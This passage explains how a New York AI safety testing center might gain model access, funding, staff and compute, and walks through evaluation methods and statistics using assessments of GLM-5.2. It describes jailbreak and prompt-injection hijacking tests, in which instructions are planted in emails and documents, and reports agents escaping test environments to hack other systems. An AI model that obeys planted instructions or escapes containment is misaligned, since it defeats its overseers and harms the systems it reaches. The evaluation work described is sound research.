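Testing a model's safeguards can violate the company's terms. OpenAI's terms of use, as of 2025, forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy bars deliberate attempts to get around its models' restrictions without its approval. A researcher who rephrases a forbidden request 200 times to see which version works is doing what these rules prohibit. The company's automated monitoring may flag the account and close it halfway through the study. If the account belongs to the university, its lawyers may object before the study begins.

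Prosecution is less likely. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorized access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorized access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. This policy less clearly protects someone who studies a model's harmful answers, because it was written with software flaws in mind.

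*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more to a testing center, because a company can suspend an account in seconds without going to court.

Europe has come closest to a general promise of this kind. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign its safety chapter to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes the models' reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. Signatories also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined.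 Companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators and can exempt models they show to be safe enough. Even so, New York's scientists may get more access by applying under this code than by relying on their own state's law.

In 2003, after the state attorney general sued, a New York court stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using a license clause that told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without the company's consent. The court found the wording deceptive because it implied that some outside rule forbade publication. That reasoning would not invalidate an honestly worded ban on attacking a model's safeguards, but the legislature could make such bans unenforceable against good-faith safety research at accredited universities. Such a law would burden developers much less than requiring them to hand over unreleased models, though Congress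 could override it.

The RAISE Act contains no protection for testers. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that it also lacks the protections California's law gives employees who report dangers. An engineer who warned the center about a problem that outside tests had missed would therefore take a greater risk than under California's law.

### Asking developers for an agreement

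A voluntary agreement could give the center more access than it could buy. For example, Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to look inside models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

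Organizations without government powers now have a kind of access that neither CAISSI nor AISI is publicly known to have. METR had evaluated these companies' models for years, so they could judge its record. It also cannot fine anyone and does not partner with a regulator.

The New York center does have such a partner, which may be its biggest problem in negotiations. It will work with DIGIT, which can pass information to the attorney general, who can sue. A developer that gives the center access to an unreleased model may be helping to collect evidence against itself. Developers can more easily give access to CAISI and AISI, because neither is a regulator or works mainly for one. New York could promise not to share findings from voluntary tests with enforcement officials, but it would then have to explain to voters why one part of the state government was keeping safety problems from another.

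A developer might have its own reasons to grant access. Large developers must soon disclose the role of outside evaluators, and a review by a public university may look more convincing than one by a contractor the company pays. The center could also offer expertise the company lacks, perhaps in hardware security or mathematical proofs about software. The center would probably do better to start with one developer and a narrow question than to ask for all the access METR has.

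Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, and like those examiners, they are there continuously instead of arriving for each new product. But a bank cannot make its examiners leave, because the law gives them the right to inspect its books, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which employs bank examiners, but nothing in the RAISE Act gives DIGIT comparable rights over AI companies.

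### Using the state's contracts

New York buys software for many employees, and it could ask for testing rights in return. A contract could allow the center to attack the product's safeguards, stop the developer from keeping the test questions, and require notice before the model changes. Those terms would solve most of the problems with ordinary accounts. They would also be fairly safe legally, as long as the state tested only what it was about to buy.

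The limits on access are mostly commercial. A $10 million contract would be 2 percent of revenue for a company just over the Act's threshold for large developers, and far less for the biggest ones. The state also often buys AI as part of another company's product, such as an office suite, and that vendor may not have the right to let anyone attack the underlying model.

However, developers seem to value governments as customers for more than the money. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1. A company that wants to sell to schools, hospitals and city governments might accept some testing in exchange for an endorsement from New York State. Even then, procurement would probably not give the state access to models that the company had not yet decided to sell.

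### Requiring access by law

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission compel access to general-purpose AI models. The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to show that the provider is complying with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It can appoint outside specialists and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

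These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million per violation under the RAISE Act.

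The Commission has had little time to use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, even the strongest access law in force may not apply before release, when CAISSI and AISI do some of their most useful work by agreement.

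A New York statute could cover that period explicitly, but it would face the same preemption and trade-secret problems as any other state access law. New York also has less bargaining power than the EU, with about 20 million people to the EU's 450 million, so a developer might threaten to withhold new models from the state. Carrying out that threat would be awkward because so many banks and publishers are in New York, but legislators could not ignore it.

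The center might also get access to models less directly. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE amendments, introduced another bill, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 1, 2028, after consulting academics, developers and others. The bill includes no right of access, but if the standards required every framework to promise independent testing before release, the attorney general could sue a developer that broke that promise. Developers could choose their own testers, so the Binghamton center would have to compete for the work. Developers would probably argue that the office was using a rule about frameworks to create a power the legislature never voted for.

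### Working through a national body

CAISI already has access to the models, so New York could try to join its tests. This would spare developers a second set of negotiations, and New York's center could contribute specialists whom the federal government struggles to hire. Some in the industry would prefer the federal government to lead. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that frontier evaluation "should be led at the federal level" because of the national security implications.

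The political fight over state AI laws is one obstacle, and confidentiality is another. CAISSI received the models under agreements with their developers and probably could not share them with a state university without the developers' consent. A company that worried about DIGIT and the attorney general would still worry if the request came through CAISSI.

AISI would be a politically easier partner, and it already funds academic research on AI safety outside Britain. It would also need developers' consent, and the US government might object if a foreign institute helped a state examine American models that federal officials considered sensitive.

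Lending staff may be more realistic than sharing models. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, employees of states and universities can work temporarily in federal agencies. A Binghamton or Cornell scientist could spend a year at CAISI testing unreleased models and return with a much better understanding of how to test them, though the results would stay with the agency.

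## Paying for staff and computing power

A scientist who returns to Binghamton after a year at CAISSI will still need money for colleagues and computers. Budgets also limit how much a testing body can do with the access it gets. If a developer offers three weeks with an unreleased model, a center whose engineers are all teaching that month can make little use of the offer.

### The national budgets

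CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). That is roughly consistent with the £66 million annual budget AISI reported in 2025, which is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

The two totals cover somewhat different spending. AISI gives some of its money to outside researchers, for example through the Alignment Project, a fund for work on keeping advanced AI under control. It also has priority access to computing that the British government bought separately, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. CAISSI borrows specialists from other departments, and their salaries don't come out of its $10 million.

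Still, the American budget is small. If an experienced engineer costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, CAISSI could employ 40 of them if it spent its whole budget on them.

The center's funding may increase. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money, even though it tests OpenAI's models. ABC News also reports an argument that closer ties to the White House could bring the center funding and prominence. But the $20 million a year in the House committee's bill would still be less than a quarter of AISI's budget.

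### What New York has committed

The $30 million gift to New York's center is the right figure to compare with the national budgets. In its FAQ, Binghamton University describes only the gift as operating money, to pay for the center's leadership, faculty researchers and research. The university's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) added the gift to the state's $25 million and announced a commitment of $55 million. That total looks generous beside CAISSI's figure, but it is a one-time sum, and nearly half of it is for a building and equipment.

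Officials have described the $25 million in several ways. In January, SUNY presented it as its own capital investment. In February, the university credited Hochul and the legislature, but by March its FAQ listed the money as "proposed". On May 28, SUNY (2026) welcomed an enacted state budget that provides capital for research facilities on its campuses for a second year in a row. The statement does not mention the center. In August, the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) again described the $25 million as an investment by SUNY, and no longer as a proposed one.

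Most likely, the legislature approved a pool of money for SUNY's research buildings, and SUNY is assigning $25 million of it to Binghamton. If so, SUNY could probably still change the amount or the timing.

It may also fall short of the building's cost. The *State University of New York 2025/2026 Capital Program Plan*, which uses data from July 2025, lists a $50 million project at Binghamton for an "AI Institute" and related faculty recruitment. It schedules $7.5 million for design in 2025–26 and $35 million for construction in 2027–28. The plan is six months older than the center's announcement, so the two projects may be different. If they are the same, the state has secured half the money. The university plans to house the center temporarily in an existing building on Vestal Parkway.

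The center's members stay at their own universities, so it needs money for salaries sooner than it needs a building. The state has been less specific about salaries than about the building. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* mentions state operating support but no amount. In June, SUNY (2026) allocated $5.8 million in new operating support to Binghamton, but that was for the whole university and mainly replaced revenue from a tuition increase that the state had ruled out. The governor's next budget proposal, due by February 1, 2027, will be the first since the November launch and may show whether the center will get its own regular budget line.

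### The gift as a yearly budget

The comparison with national institutes depends heavily on how many years the $30 million must last, which neither the donors nor the university has announced.

| If the gift lasts | Yearly value | Share of CAISSI's $10 million | Share of AISI's $86 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10 million | 100% | 12% |
| 5 years | $6 million | 60% | 7% |
| 10 years | $3 million | 30% | 3.5% |

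The university could instead invest the gift and spend only the returns, but this seems unlikely because SUNY called the gift "seed funding", which suggests that the center should spend it and then find more. At a typical payout of 4.5 percent, investing the gift would provide $1.35 million a year, enough for five engineers. The calculations below assume that the center spends the gift over five years, which is a reasonable guess.

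If that guess is right, New York has a little over half as much money as CAISSI, which is a lot for one state. Congress can renew CAISSI's $10 million every year, but the gift will run out, so the center will have to start raising money around its third year. It may turn to the same donors, who would then have more influence over it.

### Who works for the center

The center counts more than 80 researchers, but the state has not announced how many of them it will pay or for how much of their time. Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026) reports that the center will "draw on" their expertise, which could mean anything from paid work to nominal involvement. The interim co-directors, Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing, have kept their jobs at Cornell Tech and Columbia.

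A headcount of 80 is therefore a poor measure of how much work the center can do. If each researcher gives it half a day a week, the total equals 8 full-time staff, and a full day each would bring it to 16. One day a week is near the upper limit for people with ordinary faculty jobs, because American universities commonly allow professors about that much time for outside work. To get more, the center would have to pay a university to release someone from teaching, or pay the professor over the summer, which many faculty contracts leave unpaid.

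Someone has to pay for even the single day. If a senior professor costs $300,000 a year with benefits, the equivalent of 16 full-time professors costs $4.8 million a year. If the universities pay, the center receives support worth nearly as much as its $6 million yearly share of the gift. If the center pays, it has only $1.2 million a year left for everything else. Much of the comparison with CAISSI depends on who pays, which has not been published.

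Dividing the gift equally would not work well either, because each of 80 researchers would get $75,000 a year, roughly the cost of one doctoral student. The Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) gives an idea of what dedicated posts cost. It announces $70 million for more than 120 early-career posts, or at most about $583,000 for each post over its full length. At that rate, the whole $30 million would pay for about 51 posts and leave nothing for a director or for access to models. The Simons posts are for scientific discovery with AI, but the foundation and the center will recruit some of the same people.

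### Pay and recruitment

AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a special allowance on top of ordinary civil-service pay. The top of that range is about $190,000, close to the cap on most US federal salaries. In 2025, Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs at more than $300,000, not including any shares in the company.

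No government can match the developers' pay. AISI has attracted people anyway, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Yarin Gal, a professor at Oxford. It could offer them early access to important models, colleagues who knew the subject, and a chance to influence a government. The New York center would find it hard to promise early access to models.

The center has advantages over CAISI as an employer. Federal agencies hire mostly US citizens, while universities routinely hire foreigners, who make up a large share of AI researchers. SUNY campuses also employ many research staff through the Research Foundation for SUNY, a private nonprofit, so the center could probably pay engineers outside the state's civil-service pay scales. Binghamton University's recruiting plans list faculty, researchers, postdoctoral fellows and graduate students, but not software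 engineers, whom a testing program needs just as much.

### CAISSI's missing director

CAISI has its own paid staff but has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites Reuters. The head of NIST has been acting director while also running the rest of the agency. ABC News reports other departures from the center.

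In November, CAISSI and the New York center both had temporary leaders with other large jobs. That is normal for a university center in its first month, but more worrying at CAISSI, which has existed for three years and is responsible for agreements with five of the most important AI companies. Engineers can still run tests without a permanent leader, but it is harder to promise recruits that the job will be the same in a year, and they probably have better-paid offers.

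### What professors can do and what a test team can do

If a developer gives the New York center ten working days with an unreleased model, a professor who works there one day a week can spend two days testing it. Ten such professors would have 20 working days between them, the same as two full-time engineers. But the engineers could start sooner, because they would already have the test software running and have used it on the previous model, while the professors would first have to arrange a meeting.

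Full-time staff are also better at routine work. They repair a test when a software update breaks it, watch runs overnight, and put each new model through the same tasks so that the scores are comparable. Universities give little credit for this work. A doctoral student can write a thesis on a new way to detect deception in AI agents, but not on applying an existing method to another model.

A test team of 15 is unlikely to include a hardware security specialist, a virologist and someone who can prove mathematically that a program has no memory errors, but a network of 80 professors might have all three. These experts are needed only occasionally. A virologist can spend four afternoons deciding which laboratory questions separate dangerous help from textbook knowledge, and the engineers can use the questions for a year. Professors can also spend two years on a method that may fail, which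 a small test team can't do, and tenure makes it easier for them to publish results that a company or a governor dislikes.

The center could afford to combine the two. Twelve full-time engineers and test designers at $250,000 each would cost $3 million a year, half of the gift's yearly value if it is spread over five years. The other half could pay for summer salaries, students and access to commercial models. The team would be small beside AISI's, but it could be ready when a developer called, and it could turn the 80 affiliated researchers' ideas into working tests. The launch plans describe the network in detail but do not mention a team like this.

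### Empire AI's machines

New York has done more about computing. In August 2026, Empire AI switched on its second machine, Beta, at SUNY's University at Buffalo. Beta cost $40 million and uses Nvidia chips. The Office of Governor Hochul says Beta has 11 times the capacity of the first machine, Alpha, for training AI models, 40 times the capacity for inference, and 8 times the storage. The increase in inference capacity matters most to testers, because inference means running a trained model, which is most of what they do.

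The announcement does not give the number of chips. If each costs $80,000 to $130,000, including its share of networking, storage and installation, $40 million buys roughly 300 to 500. Large developers have hundreds of thousands, but they need most of them to train new models and serve millions of customers, which a testing center does not do.

Sharing the machines is the harder problem. Empire AI has ten member institutions, counting all of SUNY as one, and researchers need an approved project to use the machines. Binghamton had 10 approved projects on Alpha in February, and Alpha had supported more than 130 across the state by August. More than 300 projects, in fields from health care to climate science, were already waiting for Beta when it opened. If Beta has 400 chips and 300 projects shared them equally, each would get about 1.3 chips.

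A queue works for research that can wait, but not for a test with a deadline. Neither the state nor the consortium has announced a reserved share of computing time for the New York center. The center may get favorable treatment, since Tom Secunda, who led the gift, also chairs Empire AI's board. A formal reservation would be fairer to the other projects, because they could see how much computing time they were giving up. The pressure should ease when Empire AI completes its permanent facility, Gamma, expected by the end of 2027.

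### The memory a large model needs

How much the center should reserve depends mainly on memory. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and a computer has to hold all of them in fast memory while the model runs. An open-weight model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, needs

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes,

because 8 bits make one byte. At 16 bits the model would need twice as much memory, and at 4 bits half as much, though cutting precision can slightly change how the model behaves, and a tester would have to check for that.

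Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, is about this size. It uses only about 32 billion of its parameters to produce each token (about three-quarters of an English word). That saves a lot of computation, but all the parameters must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A model built like Kimi K2 stores about 70 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in a conversation. A long agent task might reach 100,000 tokens, which would take 7 gigabytes. Running fifty such tasks at once takes 350 gigabytes, bringing the total to 1,350 gigabytes.

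Nvidia's B200 chips have about 180 gigabytes of memory each, so a server with eight of them has about 1,440 gigabytes, just enough for the model and its fifty tasks. The older H100 chips have 80 gigabytes each, so the same job would need 17 of them, which in practice means three eight-chip servers.

Eight chips would be about 2 percent of a 400-chip machine, so Empire AI could lend them to the center permanently without much harm to other users. They are six times an average project's share, so the center is unlikely to get them by waiting in line. Renting them commercially at $4 an hour per chip would cost about $280,000 a year, which the center could afford, but that is roughly the cost of an engineer.

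### The price of testing a commercial model

The center cannot load a model onto Beta if the developer keeps the weights private. To test such a model, the center has to pay the developer's price for every token, unless the developer waives the charge.

In a hypothetical test with 500 tasks, an AI agent attempts each task ten times, making 5,000 attempts. Each attempt starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and takes 50 steps. At each step, the agent writes 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens back from its tools, such as the output of a command.

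The expensive part is easy to overlook. At each step, the model reads the entire record of the attempt again, so it processes 5,000 tokens at the first step, 7,000 at the second and 103,000 at the last. For *n* steps the total is

5,000 × *n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2,

which comes to 2.7 million tokens for 50 steps. The agent itself writes only 50,000.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, an attempt costs $13.50 for reading and $1.25 for writing. Anthropic also offered caching, which cut the price of rereading old text to $0.50 per million tokens but charged $6.25 per million to store text when it first appeared. Prices differ between models and change often, but doubling every price simply doubles the total.

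| Length of attempt | Caching discount | Cost per attempt | Cost of 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | No | $14.75 | $74,000 |
| 50 steps | Yes | $3.19 | $16,000 |
| 500 steps | Yes | $144 | $721,000 |

The bills may grow because testers will need longer tasks as agents get better at long projects. As the last row shows, a task ten times as long costs about 45 times as much, because the agent rereads a longer record at more steps. In practice, agents shorten their records by summarizing old steps, which lowers the cost but can lose important details. Testers can also run fewer attempts and accept a less certain score. Even so, testing ten commercial models on tasks of this length would cost $7.2 million, more than the center's yearly budget on the five-year guess.

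Running the 50-step test on an open-weight model would be much cheaper. If the eight-chip server runs fifty tasks at once and each produces 50 tokens a second, it would take about 28 hours to generate the 250 million tokens. Reading input and waiting for tools might extend that to three days. That would cost about $2,300 at the rental price above, and the center might pay nothing on Empire AI. The center's computing power therefore gives it an advantage with open-weight models, but it will need money to test the commercial models that most New Yorkers use.

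For short tests, staff are the largest expense. If a specialist needs two days to write and check each task, 500 tasks would take one person 1,000 working days, or about four and a half years. At $250,000 a year, that is $1.1 million. The center could reuse the tasks on later models until the answers leaked or the tasks became too easy. A $16,000 bill from a developer is small by comparison, which is another reason to hire test designers first.

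### Clearances and secure rooms

Money alone can't get a testing center's staff the security clearances they need for classified work. In the United States, a federal agency or a contractor whose facilities are already cleared must sponsor each applicant and show that the person needs a clearance. Investigators then examine the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past, which often takes most of a year for a top-secret clearance. With rare exceptions, applicants must be US citizens, which rules out many graduate students and some professors. Access to secrets about nuclear weapons design requires a separate clearance from the Energy Department.

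The university itself must also get a facility clearance before its staff can keep classified material on site. This involves vetting senior officials and appointing someone to run security. Staff can handle the most sensitive intelligence only in a special room with reinforced walls, alarms and no phones or outside network connections. A small one can easily cost $1 million.

Such a room also complicates testing. A computer inside it cannot send questions to a developer's ordinary service over the internet. To test an open-weight model, staff could carry the weights in and run them on an eight-chip server, which costs several hundred thousand dollars and generally can't go back to ordinary use. For a private model, the developer would have to install a copy in the room or offer it through a cloud service that the government has approved for classified information. Microsoft has offered OpenAI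 models in its top-secret cloud since 2025, but the customers are federal agencies.

National bodies can find staff and facilities for classified work much more easily. CAISI can turn to departments that already have cleared scientists and secure laboratories. AISI belongs to a government department that can sponsor its staff for security clearance, and its job advertisements have stated a strong preference for people who can pass a counter-terrorism check, with higher clearance for some posts. Many American universities, by contrast, keep classified research off their main campuses because it restricts who can take part and what they can publish.

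New York has places where the work could happen. SUNY's Stony Brook University helps manage Brookhaven National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory on Long Island, and the Air Force has a computing and cybersecurity research laboratory in Rome, in central New York. A few of the center's scientists could get clearances through one of these laboratories and advise on federal tests there. That would cost far less than a secure room in Binghamton, but a federal agency would have to sponsor each scientist.

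## Running a model evaluation

The federal tests a Binghamton scientist might advise on follow roughly the same steps as other model tests. Testers decide which harm concerns them, choose tasks related to it, give the model tools, run it repeatedly and score the results. They then compare the scores with those of other models or skilled people, and look for mistakes that would make the scores meaningless.

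*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), covers most of these steps. The network's ten members include the United States and Britain. The guide deals with automated tests built on existing tasks but doesn't explain how to interpret the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that CAISSI (then called CAISI) released for comment in January 2026, also covers analysis and reporting.

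Much of this was already standard in 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. The o1 report (US AISI, 2024) has sections on the number of attempts, transcript review and how to present uncertainty.

### CAISSI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example to follow because it reports the settings along with the scores. According to CAISI's announcement (2026), it finished the assessment on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after the model's release, and published it on July 17.

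NAAIMES tells testers to define what they are measuring, and why, before they choose any tasks. GLM-5.2 raised a fairly obvious concern because anyone can download it, so Z.ai cannot withdraw it or ban a user who misuses it. CAISSI examined the model's general and hacking abilities, how easily an attacker could take over an agent running on it, and how often it refused harmful requests. The results show which other models GLM-5.2 resembles, but CAISSI did not set a level at which it would call the model dangerous, so readers have to judge the risk themselves.

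CAISSI chose two sets of tasks to test hacking. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University, and the model either finds the flag or fails. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. Partial credit shows differences between models on very hard tasks, where most models would score zero if graded only on passing or failing.

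CAISSI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, using the 8-bit version that Z.ai seems to offer customers. To check the installation, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. A new testing center should do the same, because a badly configured model can perform worse without producing an error message.

For most of the coding and hacking tasks, the model worked in a standard loop called ReAct, in which it reasons about the problem, uses a tool such as a command line, reads the output and repeats. Each CTF-Archive task had a budget of one million weighted tokens. Each token the model wrote counted as 1, each new token it read counted as 0.23, and every token it read, including text it had read before, added another 0.02. An agent that wrote 1,000 tokens and received 1,000 at each step would use up the budget after about 190 steps.

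Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It tested versions of the strongest American models without the external safeguards that apply to customers. These versions were still trained to refuse some requests, so even these scores may be somewhat low.

The table gives some of the results as percentages. The figure after each ± is the standard error, which measures how much the score could vary by chance.

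| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

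To combine many such tests, CAISSI borrowed item response theory from the study of human exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The overall ranking uses results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On CAISSI's charts, a model with 400 more points of ability has ten times the odds of success. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher should have odds of 10 to 1 and solve the task 91 percent of the time.

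On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The method is useful when models have taken different tests, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. That is only roughly true of GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.8 on science questions but was 19 points behind it on PortBench.

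The results on safeguards depended heavily on how the testers asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISSI added a known jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require attack code without stating a malicious purpose. If CAISSI had used only the 30 requests, it would have greatly overestimated the model's safeguards.

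CAISSI tested for hijacking by planting an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent had to read. It tried 31 public attacks, chose the best one for each situation using one set of scenarios, and measured the success rate on another set. None of the attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

Without the separate sets, testers would probably overstate the best attack's success rate. Suppose all 31 attacks really work 10 percent of the time, and testers try each on 20 scenarios. About three times out of four, at least one attack will succeed 5 or more times, and testers who reported only the best result would report a success rate of 25 percent or more. The same thing happens when testers try many prompts and keep the one that scores highest. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests adjusting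 prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the tasks and saving the rest for the final score.

### How many tasks are enough

If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error for GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive is √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), or 2.9 percentage points, as in CAISSI's table. The score on another 285 challenges of the same kind would probably fall within two standard errors, or about 6 points, of the model's true success rate.

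The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores can be off. If the two scores have equal standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. Testers usually treat a difference as real if it is at least about twice its standard error. The next table applies this to two models that each solve about half the tasks.

| Number of tasks | Standard error of one score | Smallest difference that chance would rarely produce | True difference that testers would detect 80% of the time |
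|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7.8 points | 22 points | 31 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14 points | 20 points |
| 285 | 3.0 points | 8 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4 points | 6 points |

With 100 tasks, testers can reliably tell a model that solves 50 percent of them from one that solves 70 percent, but not from one that solves 55 percent. With 1,000 tasks, they can reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points. The last column is the one to use for planning, because a test with 100 tasks has only an even chance of showing a true difference of 14 points.

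GLM-5.2's 9-point deficit to Opus 4.8 on CTF-Archive is probably real, though it only narrowly meets this standard. Its half-point lead on GPQA Diamond is too small to show a real difference.

Testers can measure the difference between two models more precisely without writing more tasks, because both models normally attempt the same ones. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the other solves 50. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 7 points and could easily be luck. But if both models solved 48 of the same tasks, the better model alone solved 12 and the weaker one alone solved 2. Luck rarely produces a split of 12 to 2, so the standard error falls to 3.6 points and the 10-point difference becomes fairly strong evidence. Outsiders need the results for each task, not just the averages, to do this calculation.

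The formula wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero when a model succeeds always or never. CAISSI, for example, lists GPT-5.5's score on a set of 30 mathematics problems as 100.0 ± 0.0. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, so GPT-5.5 could get up to 10 percent of similar problems wrong. This matters more for dangerous abilities, since a model that fails at 100 attacks may still succeed at up to 3 percent of similar attacks, and an attacker can keep trying.

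Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. If a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 50, running each task ten times gives its exact score on those 100 tasks, but the standard error of its estimated accuracy on similar tasks stays at 5 points. Repetition improves both estimates only when the model's results vary between runs.

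This probably explains the small ± 0.9 for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. With 41 tasks, the uncertainty about browser flaws in general could be as high as 6 points, so the smaller figure seems to describe only these 41 flaws. Even for those, it may be too small. When AISI and CAISSI jointly tested another Chinese model two weeks later, they listed GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24 percent, almost three standard errors above CAISSI's 21.4. The tasks had not changed, so the likely cause is a difference in settings, which standard errors do not cover.

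### AISI's test of the same model

AISI also tested GLM-5.2, which allows an unusually direct comparison. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it asked how much time defenders with access to the best private models have to prepare before criminals can download an equally good one, which was a narrower question than CAISSI's.

AISI gave the model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It sorts these tasks by the human skill they require, from a person with technical training but little knowledge of security to an expert with more than ten years' experience. AISI also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model got ten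 runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which CAISSI had also picked as its equal. The two institutes mostly used different tasks, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 did slightly worse, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

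AISI also reports that GLM-5.2 matched its older rivals at all four skill levels. This evidence is limited because only 8 of the 70 tasks are at expert level. With 8 tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is almost 18 percentage points. Attempting each task five times does not compensate for the small number of tasks.

Results from repeated attempts also depend on how testers combine them. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that, for tests before release, the institute mainly reports the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in several attempts. If a model has a 20 percent chance on each attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The higher figure better reflects the risk from an attacker who can try again unnoticed, while the 20 percent figure is more useful to an employer who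 wants the job done properly the first time.

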